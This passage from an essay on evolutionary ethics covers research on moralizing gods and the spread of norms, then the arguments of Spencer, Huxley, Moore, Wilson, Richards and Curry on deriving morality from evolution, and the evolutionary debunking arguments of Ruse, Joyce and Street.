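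It is less clear that the moral content of the belief matters. *Gods are watching and so what?* used the same games in 15 cultures and compared people who listed moral matters among their god's concerns with people who did not. The first group put more coins in the distant cup at some sites, but the effect was not reliable across cultures. All of these results are also correlations, so they may arise because honest people imagine stern gods, not because belief in stern gods makes people honest. Priming experiments, which remind people of religion and then observe what they do, could in principle show which causes which. But *Religion and Morality* regards their evidence as tentative. In one experiment it describes, the reminders made people punish unfairness more only if they had previously given money to a religious organization.

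A second test used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information, to study 414 societies over 10,000 years. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse et al., *Nature*, 2019) reported that moralizing gods usually appeared only after a society had reached about a million people, too late to have caused its growth.

The result depended on how the researchers treated gaps in the record. Beheim and colleagues, a group that included Norenzayan and Henrich, found that 61 per cent of the data points on moralizing gods were missing, mostly from smaller societies, and that the analysis had counted each as the absence of such gods. A society without writing usually leaves no evidence of what its gods cared about, so this made small societies look as if they had no moralizing gods. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known values, or standard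 methods for estimating the missing ones, the order reversed and moralizing gods came first. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in 2021.

The retraction did not establish the rival hypothesis that moralizing religion drove the growth of societies. The Seshat researchers collected more detailed data, and in 2022 Turchin and colleagues again concluded that it had not. Their analysis suggested that war between groups, together with the resources to support it, had produced both moralizing religion and larger societies. That would still be a kind of cultural group selection, with moralizing religion as a by-product. Choosing between these accounts depends on knowing what people believed in societies for which the evidence is thin, and better statistics can only partly make up for that.

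Fitouchi, Singh, André and Baumard (2025), in *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing*, propose an explanation that needs no competition between groups. People want others to cooperate, and they assume that others will cheat less if they fear divine punishment. So each person has a reason to endorse belief in divine punishment and to teach it to children, debtors and servants. The belief can spread because people assume it works, whether or not it makes anyone more honest. That would fit the mixed results of the games. It would also explain why some religions threaten punishment for failing to pay priests or obey rulers, since those who benefit from a duty have the most reason to preach it.

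### Norms backed by force

Group competition is not the only process that can spread a norm, and the alternatives may favour some members of a group over others. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that most models of cultural evolution leave out power and assume that individuals choose whom to imitate. But when the Spanish monarchs ordered the country's Jews in 1492 to convert, leave or die, most of those who had not already converted did so, at least in name, mainly because they were threatened and not because they admired the monarchs.

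A decree does not always have such effects. In 1555 the German princes gained the right to choose their territories' religion, but the philosopher Tim Lewens observes that they tended to enforce whichever religion was already dominant.

Cofnas thinks power shaped moral norms long before there were monarchs. He follows the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that about 250,000 years ago the weaker men in human bands joined together to control the strongest, then used their collective power to enforce rules they had agreed on, such as sharing meat. Boehm found records of capital punishment in 24 of 50 mobile foraging bands, for offences that included theft and intimidating the group.

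Milder punishments are usually enough. Colin Turnbull, who lived with the Mbuti of central Africa, described a hunter named Cephu who secretly moved his net in front of the others' so that the animals would reach it first. When the camp found out, people called him an animal, threatened him with expulsion and took all his meat. A few hours later he was singing with them again.

On this account, force does not make a norm a tool of oppression, because the majority imposed rules that they expected to benefit the group. Cofnas believes they understood what the rules would do. However, the evidence comes from living foragers, and nobody can observe whether bands 250,000 years ago made decisions the same way. The equality that Boehm describes is also equality among men, so the majority's idea of the common good may not have been everyone's.

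Deference to chiefs, which probably came with settled life, has a less admirable origin. According to Cofnas, people who could store food could also hoard it, and they used morality to support rulers. An essay published by ProSocial World similarly describes how moral emphasis differs between groups. Foragers without chiefs value sharing, chiefdoms stress respect for natural superiors, and armies demand loyalty and self-sacrifice. The essay compares universal moral intuitions to anchors and local norms to the buoys that float above them.

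A chiefdom that could field more men than its neighbours would defeat them, and its norm of obedience would spread as its territory grew. The chief and the group would both have gained, but the people who obeyed were not necessarily better off. Competition can also work against rulers. Turchin and Nefedov (2009) found that elites in agrarian dynasties tended to become more numerous and corrupt until rivals who governed better displaced them.

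### Copying a better life

Norms may rarely have spread by conquest, and many may have spread because people could see that life under them was better. In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), anonymous players chose in each of 30 rounds between a group whose members could fine or reward one another and a group whose members could not. Most began in the group without fines. Free-riders soon ruined it, and the great majority of players moved to the other group and began to contribute.

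Cofnas objects that real foragers could seldom choose their society so freely, since leaving one's band might mean starving. He also notes that the players could not talk. In experiments by Ostrom and colleagues (1992), groups that could talk before playing quickly agreed on how much each member should take from a shared resource and on fines for taking more. If that is typical, people can see the point of a norm without waiting for neighbouring groups to collapse.

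Outside the laboratory, senior men among the Irakia Awa of New Guinea decided to copy the pig-rearing practices of the Fore, a more prosperous neighbouring people. A few years later some of the young men wanted to give up pigs, and the elders called them lazy and refused to discuss it. Others became Seventh-Day Adventists, whose religion forbids pork, and stopped raising pigs without serious consequences. The group had copied the practice because it seemed to make life better, but the elders decided whose interests counted in that judgement.

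Migrants provide similar evidence. Many move from countries with weak rule of law to countries where it is stronger. Unlike the children of a conquered people, they have usually compared the two, at least roughly. But they may be comparing wages rather than norms, and we can infer little from their choice about people elsewhere whose losses help make the destination country prosperous.

Norms can also spread through births, without anyone having to judge their merits. Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001) found that differences in birth rates, rather than conversions, accounted for most of the change in the relative size of American Protestant churches in the twentieth century. A norm that encourages large families will spread this way whether or not the families are happy.

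A single norm can spread in several of these ways. The sociologist Rodney Stark argues that Christians in the Roman Empire survived epidemics and shortages better because they looked after one another, and that this care also attracted converts. The emperor Constantine then gave Christianity state support, and conquest spread it further in later centuries. Someone who learned from Christianity that she should care for the sick therefore holds that belief partly because earlier people saw the good such care did, and partly because armies spread the religion.

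## Can survival value make a norm binding?

Caring for the sick may have spread partly because it kept people alive. Some thinkers have also argued that a norm gets its authority from its contribution to survival. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer made the best-known Victorian attempt at this argument in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He worried that moral rules were losing the authority they had owed to their supposed sacred origin, and that nothing was ready to replace it. He hoped to give right and wrong a scientific basis.

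### More evolved, therefore better

Spencer defines conduct as the adjustment of acts to ends, and he thinks conduct evolves as the adjustments improve. Animals become better at keeping themselves alive and raising their young. But one creature's success usually harms another. A hawk, for example, can feed its brood only by killing small birds. Spencer concludes that conduct reaches its highest form only in permanently peaceful societies, where people can pursue their ends without obstructing one another and also help one another.

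He then looks at how people use the word "good". A good knife is one that cuts, and a good jump is one that achieves its purpose. He argues that people call conduct good if it preserves the agent's life, brings up children successfully or helps others to live fully. Evolution tends towards the same three ends, so the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct.

Spencer sees that this assumes life is worth living. Someone who thought life a misfortune would blame whatever prolonged it. He answers that optimists and pessimists both think life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. He argues that pleasure is the real test because we would stop praising nursing if it always made illness more painful, or paying a debt if it always harmed the creditor. He adds that the Turcomans of Central Asia admired theft so much that they made pilgrimages to the tombs of famous robbers. He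 thinks we can show that our moral sense is better than theirs only by pointing to the misery that theft causes.

His argument therefore has four steps:

1. Whatever brings a surplus of pleasure is good.
2. Life brings a surplus of pleasure.
3. More evolved conduct produces more life.
4. So more evolved conduct is better conduct.

Only the first premise is a moral claim, and evolution does nothing to establish it. If Spencer is right about pleasure, we should return favours because doing so makes people happier, whether or not it ever helped anyone survive.

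G. E. Moore pointed out in "Naturalistic Ethics," a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that the conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant the premises. Suppose that a valley could support either 100 people, each with a surplus of 50 units of pleasure, or 1,000 people, each with a surplus of 1. The larger population has ten times as much life, all of it pleasant on balance, but only 1,000 units of pleasure against 5,000. Spencer seems to hold both that pleasure is the only good, which implies that the smaller population is better, and that more life is better as long as it is pleasant on balance, which implies that the larger one is.

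### The thief and the philanthropist

In *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture given at Oxford in 1893, the biologist T. H. Huxley, a leading advocate of Darwin's theory, accepts that our moral sentiments probably evolved. But he points out that our immoral sentiments evolved too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution may explain how we came to have both kinds of tendency, he argues, but it gives us no better reason to prefer the good ones than we had before. Similarly, knowing exactly how our sense of beauty evolved would not make a landscape look any more or less beautiful.

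Any argument that moves directly from "it evolved because it was useful" to "it is right" is open to the objection that, if it justified sharing meat, it would also justify stealing meat whenever stealing had been useful.

Spencer could reply that he recommends only the *more* evolved tendencies. Huxley answers that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only "best suited to the conditions". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants there might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, and nobody would call that change an improvement.

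Huxley also claims that society makes moral progress by combating the struggle for existence. This is less convincing, because he equates success in the struggle with ruthless self-assertion, and models of kin selection and reciprocity show that helping others can succeed too. The philosopher Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, published the same year, remarked that the lecture seemed like a recantation and that both Spencer and the critic Leslie Stephen had attacked it in print. But Huxley's point about the thief doesn't depend on a conflict between morality and nature, because it requires only that selection produced bad tendencies as well as good ones, which few biologists would deny.

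### What Hume and Moore each rule out

Critics of evolutionary ethics usually say that it "commits the naturalistic fallacy" or "derives an ought from an is", as if these were the same mistake. In *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, Curry (2006) found eight mistakes that writers call the naturalistic fallacy. They include assuming that whatever is natural is good, assuming that whatever exists ought to exist, and offering an explanation in place of a justification. Hume and Moore identified the two that matter most.

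Hume complained in 1739 that moral philosophers pass from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining how. The usual modern version of his point is that premises without an "ought" cannot logically entail a conclusion with one. Curry gives the example of a New York subway train, the Number 4, which goes to Grand Central Station. It doesn't follow that you ought to take it, because you may not want to go there. If we add that you do, we can conclude that you ought to take it, at least as far as that aim is concerned.

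In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his book, Moore argues that "good" names a simple quality that nobody can define, much as "yellow" does. A physicist can say which vibrations of light accompany yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word. Similarly, a philosopher who discovers another property that all good things share may mistakenly conclude that this property *is* goodness. Moore calls this mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

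Moore's test for the naturalistic fallacy is now known as the open-question argument. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be pointless, because it would amount to asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved. But the question is a real one, and Huxley and Spencer answered it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of the argument against Spencer, though only in passing. Moore found Spencer's language so loose that he was unsure whether Spencer had committed the fallacy, and accused him only of being influenced by it.

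Hume's and Moore's objections work together. Someone could try to get from "is" to "ought" by defining "ought" in terms of survival, so that "This act aids survival" would entail "We ought to do it". Moore's argument rules out this definition. Neither objection prevents anyone from adding an explicit moral premise, such as "We ought to do what keeps people alive", and reasoning from there. Moore also saw no fallacy in believing that evolution has, on the whole, made things better. But he thought we could believe this only if we already knew what "better" was, so he doubted that evolution could tell us much about ethics.

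A well-known weakness of the open-question argument is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Before chemists analysed water, someone could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property even though the question sounds open. But anyone who thinks goodness is the same thing as survival value needs evidence for it, as the chemists did, and the meaning of "good" does not provide any.

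### Deferring to superiors

As it stands, the argument "Deferring to superiors helped our ancestors survive, so we ought to defer to our superiors" goes straight from "is" to "ought", so Hume's objection applies. The premise is also doubtful, because mobile foragers seem to have resisted anyone who tried to lead them, but the objection would apply even if the premise were true.

A defender of the argument might reply that "We ought to do it" *means* "It helped our ancestors survive". This definition makes the argument valid, but its conclusion then only repeats its premise. An employee wondering whether to obey her manager would learn that obedience helped her ancestors survive, but not whether she should obey.

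He might instead add the premise that we ought to do whatever helped our ancestors survive. This is a moral principle and it answers the employee, but it also requires many things she would regard as terrible. Raiding other tribes for food probably helped some of our ancestors survive, so anyone who accepts the principle because it supports deference must also accept that we ought to raid.

A more attractive premise is that we ought to do what helps people survive *now*. Firefighters in a burning building are more likely to get out alive if they obey one commander, so they ought to defer. A nurse who notices that a doctor has prescribed a fatal dose can save the patient only by refusing to defer, so she ought to refuse. Both conclusions seem right, but they depend on the present effects of deference and on the value of human life. Our ancestors' experience is at most weak evidence about those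 effects.

He might finally argue that the employee should defer if she wants to keep her job. Like the advice about the subway, this is good advice for someone with that aim, and it would be equally good if deference had never helped anyone survive.

### Progress, genes and rainforests

T. H. Huxley's grandson Julian, also a biologist, gave the same Oxford lecture in 1943 and defended what his grandfather had attacked. He thought that evolution had a direction but no purpose. In a passage quoted in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse 2009), he says that one line of evolution has led to higher and higher levels of organization and culminated in human beings, who find some of their experiences valuable for their own sake. He calls this "the most desirable direction of evolution" and concludes that it is right to promote whatever helps people realize higher values.

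The words "desirable" and "higher" already contain the moral premise. By Huxley's own account, people find some experiences more valuable than others, and he uses their judgments to decide which of evolution's many directions, including those that led to tapeworms, is the good one.

Ruse, a philosopher of biology, thinks that all the traditional defenders of evolutionary ethics rely on a belief in progress, and that evolutionary biology does not support it. He remarks that the AIDS virus is biologically far more successful than the gorilla, but that nobody thinks it has greater moral worth. His examples also show that people have used the belief to support very different politics. In 1851 Spencer opposed public relief for the poor on the ground that it encouraged "the reckless and incompetent" to multiply. Julian Huxley wanted scientists to help plan the state, and he admired the Tennessee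 Valley Authority, an enormous system of dams built by the American government. Both men probably held their political views before they appealed to evolutionary progress to support them.

The biologist E. O. Wilson, a founder of sociobiology (the study of the biological basis of social behaviour), revived the project in the 1970s. In 1975 he suggested that it was time to take ethics temporarily out of the hands of philosophers and have it "biologicized", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Three years later, in *On Human Nature*, he proposed the survival of the human gene pool as a basic value. The philosopher Peter Singer reconstructed his argument this way: our genes came from a common pool and will return to one, so we ought not to do anything that endangers the pool. Singer objected that this conclusion also requires the premise that we ought not to endanger the long-term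 survival of our genes, which Wilson had neither stated nor defended.

The premise is easy to question once stated. If doctors could replace the gene for a painful hereditary disease, few parents would object that the old gene deserved to survive. Parents care more about their children and grandchildren than about the genes their descendants carry.

Wilson later replied that scientists constantly move from one kind of statement to another. They go from molecules bouncing around a container to temperature and pressure, and nobody calls this a fallacy. He saw no reason why we could not also move from "Humans need the forests" to "We ought to preserve them". But the physicists' inference depends on a principle that connects the motion of molecules with temperature, and they can test it with a thermometer. Wilson's inference depends on the principle that we ought to secure what humans need. No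 instrument could test this principle, and most people accept it because they already care about human beings.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, a prominent critic of sociobiology, separates several projects that Wilson tended to conflate. Kitcher accepts using evolutionary history to explain how people came to have moral codes, but he rejects deriving new basic moral principles from it. He does allow that biology can help us reach new moral conclusions when we combine it with principles we already hold. For example, someone who believes that it is wrong to cause needless pain might learn that fish feel pain and conclude that she should stop keeping them in bad conditions. The fact about fish supports her conclusion only when combined with her principle. Kitcher thinks the remaining project, using evolution to answer questions about the nature of moral truth, is harder to dismiss.

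Wilson's argument for preserving the forests is of a kind that Kitcher allows, because it combines a biological fact with a value that nearly everyone shares. By 1986, however, Wilson and Ruse had given up on justifying morality and were arguing that our belief in objective moral duties is an illusion that helps us cooperate. Ruse accepts that it is a fallacy to derive duties from evolution. He thinks his own view avoids the fallacy because it denies that morality has any foundation, evolutionary or otherwise.

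### Richards and the good of the community

Also in 1986, the historian of science Robert Richards published *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics*, which tries to rescue the derivation. He argues that natural selection, including selection between groups, has disposed humans to act for the good of their community, and that acting morally means acting for the community's good. He concludes that humans ought to act for the community's good. Richards admits that he is deriving a norm from facts but denies that this is a mistake. He argues that we make similar inferences whenever we know how things work, as when we see lightning and say that there ought to be thunder.

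"Ought" can express a prediction or a moral requirement. If we see lightning and say there ought to be thunder, but hear none, we have only made a bad prediction. If a treasurer steals from her village, we may also have made a bad prediction, but our main complaint is that she did wrong. Richards needs the moral sense of "ought", but his example supports only the predictive one.

Moore's question applies to his second premise, since we can ask whether it is always right to serve the good of one's community. Suppose a chief orders his men to attack a neighbouring valley. The attack will succeed, and their people will eat better for years. The attack would serve the community's good, but it doesn't seem right. A defender could say that the community includes the people in the next valley. But competition between groups would not favour a disposition to treat them as part of the community, and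 Turkana warriors show no such disposition towards the peoples they raid. The wider sense of "community" has to come from a moral view that evolution did not supply.

Richards's most interesting reply is that every moral theory has to stop somewhere. When philosophers defend their first principles, they eventually appeal to the judgments people make in clear cases, which is also an appeal to fact. He sees no reason to hold an evolutionary theory to a higher standard. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a proof of ethical first principles. However, it means that our moral judgments, not evolution, support his principle. We can judge that the community's good matters without knowing that selection made us care about it, and learning this would not change our minds if we judged otherwise.

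### Curry and evolved desires

Curry, who later led the survey of 60 societies, starts from Hume's view that reason can help us achieve our goals, but only our passions can set them. Hume thought that morality was based on the passions that promote the common good, such as sympathy and affection for our families. Curry adds that natural selection can explain why we have these passions, but he does not try to derive duties from the history of our species. On his account, the passions are adaptations for cooperation, and moral values are the goals they set.

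Hume's gap is no obstacle to this view, because the desire is one of the premises. If you want to punish cheats and Derek has cheated, then you ought to punish Derek. Evolution may explain why you want to punish cheats, but the argument has no premise about evolution. Curry also accepts that many natural things are bad. He says a passion is moral because it promotes the common good.

Curry's answer to Moore is more doubtful. He claims that Moore agreed with Hume that goodness exists in the mind and not in objects, so Moore's fallacy is only the mistake of looking for goodness in the outside world. But Moore describes good as a "unique property of things", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes him as a non-naturalist realist. Moore also rejects a psychological definition of the good as what we desire to desire, because we can still ask whether what we desire to desire is good.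 We can ask the same about whatever our cooperative passions approve of. Curry's claim that his theory is about what moral values are is easier to defend. He could then reply that moral values turn out to be the goals of certain passions, just as water turned out to be H₂O.

The remaining objection is that Curry has explained our values without justifying them. Curry thinks the demand for justification makes no sense, and compares it to asking whether sugar is *really* sweet. Humans evolved to find sugary foods sweet, and there is no sweetness apart from how things taste to us. If moral goodness also depends on our responses, it makes no sense to ask whether the things we approve of are really good. Like Richards, Curry points out that justification has to end somewhere. Theologians stop at God's commands, relativists at social conventions, and Humeans at certain passions. Singer had argued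 that because Wilson's argument lacked a premise, science could never find values in human nature. Curry correctly replies that the failure of one argument does not show this.

The comparison with sweetness works for the question of whether a cake is sweet, but it is less helpful for the question of whether to eat it. A man with diabetes can agree that the cake is sweet, and even that he craves it, and still wonder whether he should have a slice. In the same way, a soldier may feel strongly that it is right to obey his commander and still reasonably wonder whether to obey an order to burn down a village.

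Curry can answer that the soldier should consult his other passions, such as sympathy for the villagers, and that there is nothing else to consult. He could add that the passions that count morally are the ones that promote the common good. If this is only a definition of "moral" passions, it gives the soldier no reason to follow them when he would rather be promoted. If it means that he ought to follow them, it is a moral premise, and the fact that they evolved does not support it. Curry can accept the first reading, because he never claimed that survival value makes a norm binding. But then evolution no longer justifies anything, though it may still explain why the soldier feels both loyalty to his commander and pity for the villagers. Selection presumably favoured both feelings, so knowing that they evolved will not help him choose between them.

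## How does evolutionary origin cast doubt on moral beliefs?

The soldier's loyalty and his pity probably both evolved, and knowing this doesn't tell him which to follow. It might lead him to trust neither. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form that arguments for this kind of distrust share. Applied to all of morality, it is:

1. Causal premise: our evolutionary history explains why we have the moral beliefs we have.
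2. Epistemic premise: evolution does not track moral truth.
3. Conclusion: our moral beliefs are not justified.

A process tracks the truth about something if it tends to produce beliefs because they are true. Forming beliefs by flipping a coin doesn't track the truth, and neither does the devotion of a mother who would admire her son whatever he did. He may deserve her admiration, but her admiration is no evidence that he does.

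The conclusion matters most for beliefs that people can't defend with further arguments. People can often defend one moral belief by appealing to another, but eventually they reach one they accept only because it seems right. If evolution would have made that belief seem right whether or not it was, they have nothing left to support it with.

### Darwin's bees

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours, but he didn't think it would be the same conscience. In the second edition (1874), he wrote that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

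A woman in this society who spared her brother would feel guilty, just as we might feel guilty about ignoring a friend who once helped us. She would be as sure of her duty as we are of ours, because both feelings benefited the groups or individuals that had them. If she is mistaken, it is hard to see why we should trust our own certainty more.

A realist could answer that she isn't mistaken, because people who lived like bees really would have different duties. But it is hard to accept that killing one's brother could be a duty. Henry Sidgwick, whom Darwin quotes in a note, answered instead that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had limited theirs by killing baby girls.

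Darwin drew no sceptical conclusion and called the moral sense the noblest of human attributes. When the writer Frances Cobbe predicted that general acceptance of his theory would end virtue, he replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so weak.

### How much evolution has to explain

The causal premise must show more than that a belief has some causes unconnected with its truth, since Kahane points out that every belief does. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this does not cast doubt on relativity. To undercut a belief, these causes must rule out any influence that does track the truth, such as good reasons that the believer found later.

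The premise is less demanding in another respect, because debunkers don't need to know which evolutionary story is correct, as long as some story of the right kind is. They also don't need to show that a moral tendency was useful. If it spread by genetic drift, the random fluctuation of gene frequencies, its origin would be even more like a coin flip. But they do need some evidence that we have innate tendencies towards particular moral beliefs.

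Some philosophers use the argument selectively. Singer, for example, thinks that natural selection explains our partiality towards family and those who help us, but not the principle that we should care about everyone equally. Kahane doubts that the argument can be limited to partiality. He imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard, and a critic who tells him that his backyard is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Similarly, if selection made us care about our relatives regardless of whether they matter, extending that concern to strangers does not make it more justified. An egoist could then use Singer's method to reject concern for others altogether.

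Ruse, Joyce and Street avoid this difficulty by applying their arguments to morality as a whole.

### Ruse: an illusion that makes us cooperate

Ruse thinks selection gave us a real, unselfish concern for others because cooperation was in our interests as social animals. But concern alone would not be enough. If you steal my money and I think theft is merely something I dislike, I have no authority to criticize you, and you have no reason to care what I dislike. Ruse argues that morality would soon collapse if everyone thought this way. Selection therefore also made us believe that theft is *really* wrong, whatever anyone feels about it. In his view this belief is an illusion, and it works because we don't recognize it as one.

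An obvious objection is that we can explain a belief without showing it to be false. Evolution gave us the eyes with which we see a train coming, and the train is real. Ruse thinks a better comparison is with the spiritualists whom many bereaved families consulted during the First World War. Parents heard comforting messages from sons they believed were dead, some of whom turned out to be alive in field hospitals. The parents' grief explains why they heard the messages, so we have no need to suppose that the sons were speaking.

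The comparison suggests at most that we don't need moral truth to explain our moral feelings. We already had good reasons to think that the dead don't send messages, and a son who comes home alive can't have sent one, but nothing similar could show that there is no moral truth.

Ruse has a second argument, based on what he calls the "John Foster Dulles" system of morality. Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, believed he had a duty to hate the Russians and knew that they hated him. Because each side expected the other to retaliate, they kept the peace. Ruse suggests that humans could have evolved to think hating their neighbours was their highest duty, and might still have cooperated well enough. If so, the true morality might be one we would never suspect. But Ruse thinks an objective morality would have to be discoverable by decent people who try hard to find it.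 Since evolution gives us no assurance of this, he concludes that there is no such morality.

This conclusion depends on the claim that moral truth must be discoverable, which a realist can deny. Without that claim, the Dulles example shows only that we might be badly wrong about morality.

Ruse's position is close to error theory, because he thinks that people who call theft objectively wrong are saying something false. Lillehammer (2003), in *Debunking morality*, distinguishes three ways of using empirical discoveries to undermine moral judgments, one of which is to show that the judgments rest on ignorance or false belief. Ruse's argument fits this description well. But Ruse says he is sceptical only about the foundations of morality, not about what it tells us to do. He compares it to baseball, where three outs end a team's turn at bat and no higher authority determines whether they should.

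Ruse's account most threatens the practical part of morality's authority. Suppose I would rather not return a favour. I feel that I must return it whether I want to or not, and on Ruse's account that feeling is the only basis for the "must". He is confident that his readers won't pillage after learning this, because the feeling is too strong. He may be right, but a prediction about what people will do gives someone without the feeling no reason to act morally.

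### Joyce: an explanation that doesn't need moral facts

Joyce's argument in *The Evolution of Morality* does not require moral beliefs to be false. According to Adams (2007), in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce thinks moral judgments have "practical clout", meaning that people take them to apply to everyone and to carry authority whatever a person wants. Joyce argues that selection favoured a tendency to make these judgments because they strengthened people's motivation and helped them to coordinate. For example, someone who thinks he *must* repay a favour is less likely to talk himself out of it than someone who only thinks it would be wise.

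This explanation works whether or not he really must repay it. In a passage Kahane quotes, Joyce says that the story of how our moral beliefs arose "nowhere presupposes that the beliefs in question are true". The models of kin selection and reciprocity don't presuppose this either.

Evolutionary origin does not cast the same doubt on arithmetic. If a mother sends five children to fetch water, four come back, and she believes that five minus four is zero, she will not look for the fifth. Her belief is dangerous because it is false, so we can't explain why selection favoured better arithmetic without assuming that one child really is missing. But we can explain why it favoured a sense of duty towards the child whether or not there is such a duty.

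Joyce infers that the process that produced our moral beliefs was independent of their truth, and that we have "no grounds one way or the other for maintaining these beliefs". We are like someone who learns that a pill caused their belief about Napoleon but has no history book to check it against. If the argument works, it removes the epistemic authority of all four of our norms, including the ones we like.

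Joyce challenges only the claim that people have duties regardless of what they want, which leaves some practical authority in place through reasons that depend on their wants. A woman who values her neighbours' help still has reason to return it, and a weak man who doesn't want to be hurt still has reason to give way to a strong one. Joyce also suggests that we might have practical reasons to keep talking in moral terms, accepting morality as a useful fiction without believing it.

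### Street: why universals are the easiest target

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about everything we value, including our own survival, which is a broader target than Joyce's. She begins with six judgments that people seem to make in nearly all cultures. One is that we owe more help to our own children than to "complete strangers". Another is that if someone has treated you well, that is "a reason to treat that person well in return". The other four concern survival, the interests of family members, admiration for altruists and the punishment of people who do deliberate harm.

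She then reverses all six judgments. People could have thought that a kindness is a reason to harm the person who did it, or that they owe more to strangers than to their own children. If people everywhere believed such things, that would be strong evidence that selection had not shaped our values. Instead, we find the judgments we would expect if it had.

Moral universals fit this premise best because natural selection explains patterns in a population rather than the opinions of individuals. In Street's example, it might explain why most people favour their relatives, but not why George W. Bush does. It is also unlikely to explain a conviction found only in a single valley, which probably has a local history. Some universals also have parallels in other species. Chimpanzees, for example, seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

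Street thinks that selection favoured simple tendencies to experience some actions as called for, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than finished moral beliefs. On her view, language and reflection came much later. People can reject what these tendencies suggest, but she thinks that if the tendencies had been very different, our considered beliefs would have been different too. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. If we had evolved in a similar way, we would probably have a different view of infanticide.

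Of our four norms, favouring kin and returning favours are on Street's list. Respect for possession could plausibly be added, since many animals show it. Deference to chiefs, however, may have come from settled life and from rulers who benefited. Someone who distrusts deference for that reason is making what Kahane calls a historical debunking argument, of the kind associated with Marx and Nietzsche.

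Street's dilemma could still apply to deference. She says that any cause of our values, not just evolution, would raise it if the cause were influential enough and scientists could explain its influence without mentioning moral truth. If villagers adopted the rule of first possession to stop quarrels over fishing spots, that explanation might serve her argument as well as a genetic one would.

### A coincidence or a bad explanation

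Street asks realists how natural selection is related to the moral truths they believe exist independently of our attitudes. If they say there is no relation, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Even if the only possible judgments were Street's six and their reversals, there would be 64 combinations, and at most one would be entirely correct. The real number of possible moral outlooks is vastly larger. Street concludes that, on this view, most of our evaluative judgments would probably be false, which she finds far-fetched.

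One reply, suggested by Sidgwick's superior bee, is that we can reflect on our values and correct them, as a sailor with a compass can correct for the tide. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she denies that it is independent of selection in the way a compass is independent of the tide. When a woman asks whether she is right to favour her own children, she has to appeal to something else she values, such as fairness, and selection influenced that too. If most of her starting values are mistaken, checking them against each other will not correct them.

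The realist might say instead that selection did track moral truth. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have made humans able to respond to reasons, just as it made cheetahs fast and gave giraffes long necks. On this "tracking account", our ancestors survived and reproduced more successfully because they could see what they had reason to do.

Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and that there is a better one. On her "adaptive link account", evaluative judgments helped our ancestors reproduce by linking circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex links a hot surface to pulling one's hand away. For example, the judgment that favours deserve a return links being helped to helping back. We do need to track the truth about some things, such as who helped us, but our ordinary factual beliefs do that, and the evaluative judgment only has to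 produce the response.

The adaptive link account is simpler, because it explains the same judgments without assuming any independent moral truths. It is also clearer. Noticing fires and predators helped people survive because both can kill, but it is much less clear how failing to notice a moral truth would have harmed anyone's chances of having children. Parents who thought they ought to care for their children did so, and more of those children survived. Adding that the parents were right does not improve this explanation.

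The adaptive link account also explains judgments we now reject. People tend to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. This tendency makes sense if it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A defender of the tracking account can hardly say that people have it because outsiders really deserve less. Respect for prior possession raises a similar difficulty for the tracking account. In Maynard Smith's model, a rule that newcomers win would be as stable as the rule that holders win, and people who grew up with the newcomer rule might well have felt that newcomers had a right to what they took.

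Street considers two ways a realist might escape her argument. One is to identify moral facts with natural facts that our ancestors could plausibly have detected. Suppose that being good *is* promoting cooperation, as Curry's theory suggests. Selection could certainly have made us notice who cooperates, but we would still have to know that goodness is cooperation and not, say, obedience or the greatest total pleasure. Street argues that we can decide this only by relying on our moral judgments, so the question of how selection influenced those judgments comes up again. If the identification depends on our attitudes, the view escapes her argument, but by her definition it is no longer realist.

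The other is to treat moral insight as a by-product. Selection never favoured the ability to do astrophysics, but we have it because selection favoured more general abilities. Street answers that an ability to detect independent moral truths would have to be highly specialized, and so would be no more likely than an eye to arise by accident. This answer is less convincing if the ability is just general reasoning applied to moral questions, a possibility many realists rely on.

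### What remains if realism is false

Street argues that our moral beliefs would be unjustified if realism were true. Since she thinks most of them are justified, she rejects realism.

Street avoids the coincidence by rejecting realism. On her view, evaluative truths depend on our evaluative attitudes. Selection gave us many of those attitudes, including concern for our children and gratitude for help, and what is valuable depends on which of them survive scrutiny in light of the others. So it is no surprise that selection led us to value things that really are valuable, because it helped determine what is valuable for us. We can still make mistakes; for example, a man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgment would not survive thorough scrutiny in light of everything else he values.

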